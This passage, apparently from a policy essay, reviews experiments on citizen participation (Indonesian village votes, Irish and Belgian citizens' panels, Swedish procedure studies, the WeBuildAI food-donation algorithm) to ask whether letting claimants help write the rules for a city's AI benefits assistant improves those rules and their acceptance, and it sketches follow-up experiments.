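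If low scores on the claimants' criteria predicted the bad outcomes better than low scores on the lawyers' criteria did, the city should give claimants a larger part in writing the tests. If the lawyers' criteria predicted better, claimants' approval would be a poor reason to launch an assistant. If each predicted harms that the other missed, the city would need both. The city should also check whether the sets of criteria would have led it to buy different assistants. If they all favoured the same one, who wrote the criteria would matter much less for that purchase.

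A smaller experiment could measure the two blind spots directly. Researchers would mix ordinary answers with some that are false and some that are correct but unusable, such as one telling a cleaner paid in cash to upload a payslip. They would first need to confirm with people in those situations that the unusable answers were in fact unusable. Claimants and officials would then each mark the answers they would reject.

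## Whether taking part makes people accept the rules

A benefits assistant could follow good rules and still fail if claimants don't trust it. Experiments can test Abiri's prediction that people accept AI rules more readily when the public has written them.

### Direct votes in Indonesian villages

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 villages that were applying for money for roads, irrigation and similar projects. Each village proposed one general project and one that only women chose. All the villages drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way. In 32 villages, the choices were then made at meetings, as usual, which about 48 people attended, mostly officials and local representatives. In the other 17, picked at random, every adult could vote, and turnout averaged 79%, or 807 people per village.

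Voting did not change the type of general project that villages chose, although it moved some projects to smaller and more central hamlets. But across both projects, the share of villagers who said the choice matched their wishes at least somewhat rose by 21 percentage points, and overall satisfaction with the programme rose by 13 points. The share who said they would contribute labour, money or food rose by 17 points. Most of the gain in satisfaction remained after Olken accounted for what each village had chosen, where it would be built and whether the villager had wanted it.

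Only women could vote on the women's project, and they were more satisfied with it as a result. Men in the same villages were no more satisfied, though they had probably heard about the vote. This suggests that people value having a say themselves more than knowing that others had one. The evidence is rough because Olken interviewed only five people per village.

The interviews also took place before anyone knew which projects would get money. A forum of villages later funded 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the women's projects, so most villagers were expressing satisfaction with a project they did not get that year. The effect was also much weaker in richer places. Olken estimates that voting raised perceived fairness by about 12% of the scale in a village poorer than 90% of the others, and not at all in one richer than 90%. Approval of the village head and the president did not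 change anywhere, which is a further reason to doubt that a popular drafting process would repair trust in the agency behind it.

### Hearing about a citizens' panel

Most claimants would hear about a drafting group but not join it. Suppose 30 of a city's 10,000 claimants join one, and their acceptance of the rules rises by 3 points on a ten-point scale. The average among all claimants rises by 30 × 3 / 10,000, or 0.009 points, so any larger effect has to come from claimants who didn't take part.

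Researchers have studied people who did not take part less than those who did. Van der Does and Jacquet (2021), in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, searched two decades of research on citizens' panels and found 60 studies of either non-participants or long-term effects on participants.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether they wanted a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each person then read a fictional account of a decision that went against their preference, made either by parliament or by referendum. In some versions, a randomly chosen panel had first given advice, recommending either the respondent's preferred option or the one that won. The table shows average scores out of 10, calculated from the study's estimates.

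| Final decision | Panel's advice | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | No panel | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | No panel | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

When parliament followed a panel that had recommended against them, people on the losing side thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result. When parliament overruled a panel that had agreed with them, their scores were almost the same as with no panel. A referendum without a panel scored slightly higher than a panel without a referendum, which is consistent with Olken's finding that people value their own vote.

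The gains from panels came only from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. This is encouraging for a benefits office, since many claimants probably distrust it. However, distrusting politicians is different from distrusting an agency that can stop your income.

A panel may have this effect even if its members aren't chosen by lottery. Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021), in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people considered a decision more legitimate if a randomly selected panel had taken part than if no citizens had, but no more legitimate than if the participants had selected themselves. A city may still want a lottery to reduce participation bias, but it shouldn't assume that the public will see the decision as more legitimate because of it.

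### When the government ignores the advice

A Belgian experiment suggests that consulting a panel and then ignoring it can make people less willing to accept a decision than not consulting one. More than 3,000 people read about a government with an extra €10 million to spend on transport. On seven-point scales, they rated the process 0.64 points fairer when the government adopted both of a panel's recommendations than when it decided alone, and 0.64 points less fair when it adopted neither. Their willingness to accept the decision was 0.45 points higher in the first case and 0.53 points lower in the second. Adopting one of the two recommendations seemed slightly worse than having no panel.

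The Irish experiment found no such backlash, perhaps because of how it introduced the subject. All the Irish respondents read that the government could ask a panel for advice, including those who then learned that it hadn't. The Belgian comparison group read nothing about panels. Some of the Irish respondents may have been disappointed to learn there was no panel, which would make even a panel that was ignored look better by comparison. Claimants who had never expected the agency to consult them would be more like the Belgian comparison group.

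In both countries, holding a panel and then ignoring its recommendation did little or nothing to make people accept the decision. But the researchers told people plainly what the panel had recommended and what the government did. An agency might not be so clear, and people might not notice. About a third of the Irish respondents who had read about a panel could not correctly recall its recommendation at the end of the survey. Only a little over 60% had heard of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which dealt with abortion. Far fewer people would hear about a group drafting rules for a benefits assistant, so the city would have to tell users about it, perhaps in the assistant itself.

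### Whether the panel resembles the public

People may trust a panel more if they think its members are like them. In a survey of about 1,000 people in Northern Ireland, respondents who rated a panel's members one point more similar to themselves on an eleven-point scale were, on average, 0.57 points more willing to accept its conclusions, also on an eleven-point scale. This estimate accounts for whether respondents liked the outcome. But the survey cannot show that similarity caused the acceptance, because people who already like the idea of a panel may be more likely to see its members as similar to themselves.

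Experimental results are less consistent. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow varied how a panel in Northern Ireland was selected and found no overall effect on its perceived legitimacy, although individuals differed. In a later Irish experiment, respondents received exact figures on a panel's make-up. A panel that matched the population raised perceived fairness by 17% of the scale. The gain was about half as large when the panel had 5 percentage points too many graduates, and there was no gain when it had 20 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent.

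These results create a problem for a city that reserves half of its drafting seats for claimants. Claimants may find such a group more convincing, but other residents may see it as biased against them. The experiment did not test that reaction, because it said the group's makeup differed from the population's without giving a reason. Residents might object less if the city explained that claimants bear the penalties. If they still objected, the city would have to decide whether it needed acceptance more from claimants or from other residents.

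### Whether people get what they want

All of these effects may be small compared with the effect of getting a favourable decision. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable if it went their way.

Swedish researchers reached a similar conclusion from 28 experiments. In some, people read about a proposed ban on religious symbols in schools. In others, school classes received about $290 to either donate to charity or spend on a party. The researchers varied who made the decision and how, and found that the outcome mattered much more than the procedure.

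They explain the weak effect of procedure as a chain with two links. A change in procedure first has to make people think the process is fairer, and that belief then has to make them more willing to accept the decision. If a is the size of the first effect and b the size of the second, then:

Effect of procedure on acceptance = a × b

Suppose that drafting the rules with claimants raises perceived fairness by 1 point, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points. Drafting with claimants then raises acceptance by only 0.4 points, even though both effects exist. The outcome can affect acceptance directly, and it also influences how fair people think the process was.

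This finding is less damaging to coproduction than it first appears. Before using the assistant, few claimants have a firm view on its opening sentence. They probably care most about getting the right payment and avoiding a penalty. If claimants write better rules, users may accept those rules because of the results, without learning who wrote them. If the rules are no better, the Swedish experiments suggest that the fact that claimants wrote them will not make up for a lost payment.

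### A rule for sharing donated food

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to let people build an algorithm for their own service. A nonprofit in Pittsburgh had to decide which organisation should get each food donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh distance against poverty. For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings.

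With three possible recipients, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three people's models rank a nearby pantry first, a pantry in a poor area second and a large shelter third, while two people's models rank the pantry in the poor area first, the shelter second and the nearby pantry third. The nearby pantry gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and the pantry in the poor area gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The donation goes to the pantry in the poor area, although three of the five models ranked the nearby pantry first.

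Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that the process improved perceived fairness and the distribution of food. The project shows that people without technical training can shape an algorithm's priorities. But the sample was small, and people who have spent hours building a rule may well like it more than people who are only subject to it. A trade-off between distance and poverty is also easier to express in numbers than the way an assistant should talk to a frightened claimant.

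Benefit claimants may be harder to persuade. In the study that the Max Planck Society described, even a right of appeal barely changed benefit recipients' attitudes to AI. Being told that other claimants helped write the rules seems unlikely to reassure them more than a right they could use themselves.

### What acceptance can and cannot show

The villagers in Olken's study had real power, because the project with the most votes became the village's proposal. The projects may have stayed the same because the usual meetings were already choosing what most people wanted. Critics of participation without binding power could still read the result as a warning that an agency can please people without changing anything, but the experiments on ignored panels are a better test of empty participation. Those experiments give agencies little reason to think it works once people find out.

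An agency could still win undeserved acceptance by announcing that "claimants helped to write these rules" without mentioning what officials had deleted. Higher trust in a later survey would not show whether the process met any of Pandey and Saxena's four conditions, such as a legal power to refuse.

Low acceptance can be just as misleading. Suppose the city council hears claimants and other residents, publishes its reasons, and uses its statutory authority to put the warning first. Some residents may resent the decision for years, but that alone would not make it illegitimate. In Ireland, even after a referendum went the way a panel had advised, the losing side rated the process only about 7 out of 10 for fairness.

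Böker argues in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* that legitimacy depends on citizens actively demanding justification from the authorities, and that panels can undermine this because they are so useful to those authorities. On this view, a drafting group that made other claimants stop complaining might leave the rules less legitimate. That seems too pessimistic if the group publishes the demands that officials refused, since other claimants could then take them up. But Böker's argument is a good reason not to treat a fall in complaints as proof of success.

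Acceptance still matters in practice because claimants who distrust the assistant may not tell it enough to get help. But if investigators can read what claimants type, a process that makes claimants less wary could leave them worse off.

### An experiment on informed acceptance

To test whether authorship makes claimants accept rules, researchers could show them a fictional city's rule on cash earnings and vary who they are told wrote it. In one version, officials wrote the rule and courteously explained their reasons. In another, claimants and officials wrote it together. In a third, they wrote it together, but a manager then removed one of the claimants' sentences. Each claimant would first say whether they preferred an official's draft or a claimant's, and would then see one of the two. The researchers could then compare the effect of authorship with the effect of getting the preferred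 rule.

Germann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.58 points for a panel whose advice prevailed. If the effect on acceptance were that large, a study would need about 320 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The researchers would measure acceptance twice, first after a one-line statement of who wrote the rule, and then after a full account of what each side had asked for and who had the final say. If acceptance rose after the short statement but fell back after the full account, the rise would have depended on people knowing little about the process. If acceptance stayed high, the city would have a better reason to think it was deserved. If the officials' courteous explanation raised acceptance as much as joint drafting did, a city that mainly wanted acceptance could explain its rules better instead of drafting them jointly.

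An invented city can't show what people do when their own money is at stake. A real city should therefore ask claimants again, some months after launch, whether they accept the rules, and separate those who helped write the rules from those who only heard about the drafting and those who didn't hear about it. It should also ask people who have since had a penalty, because they have the most reason to reject the rules.
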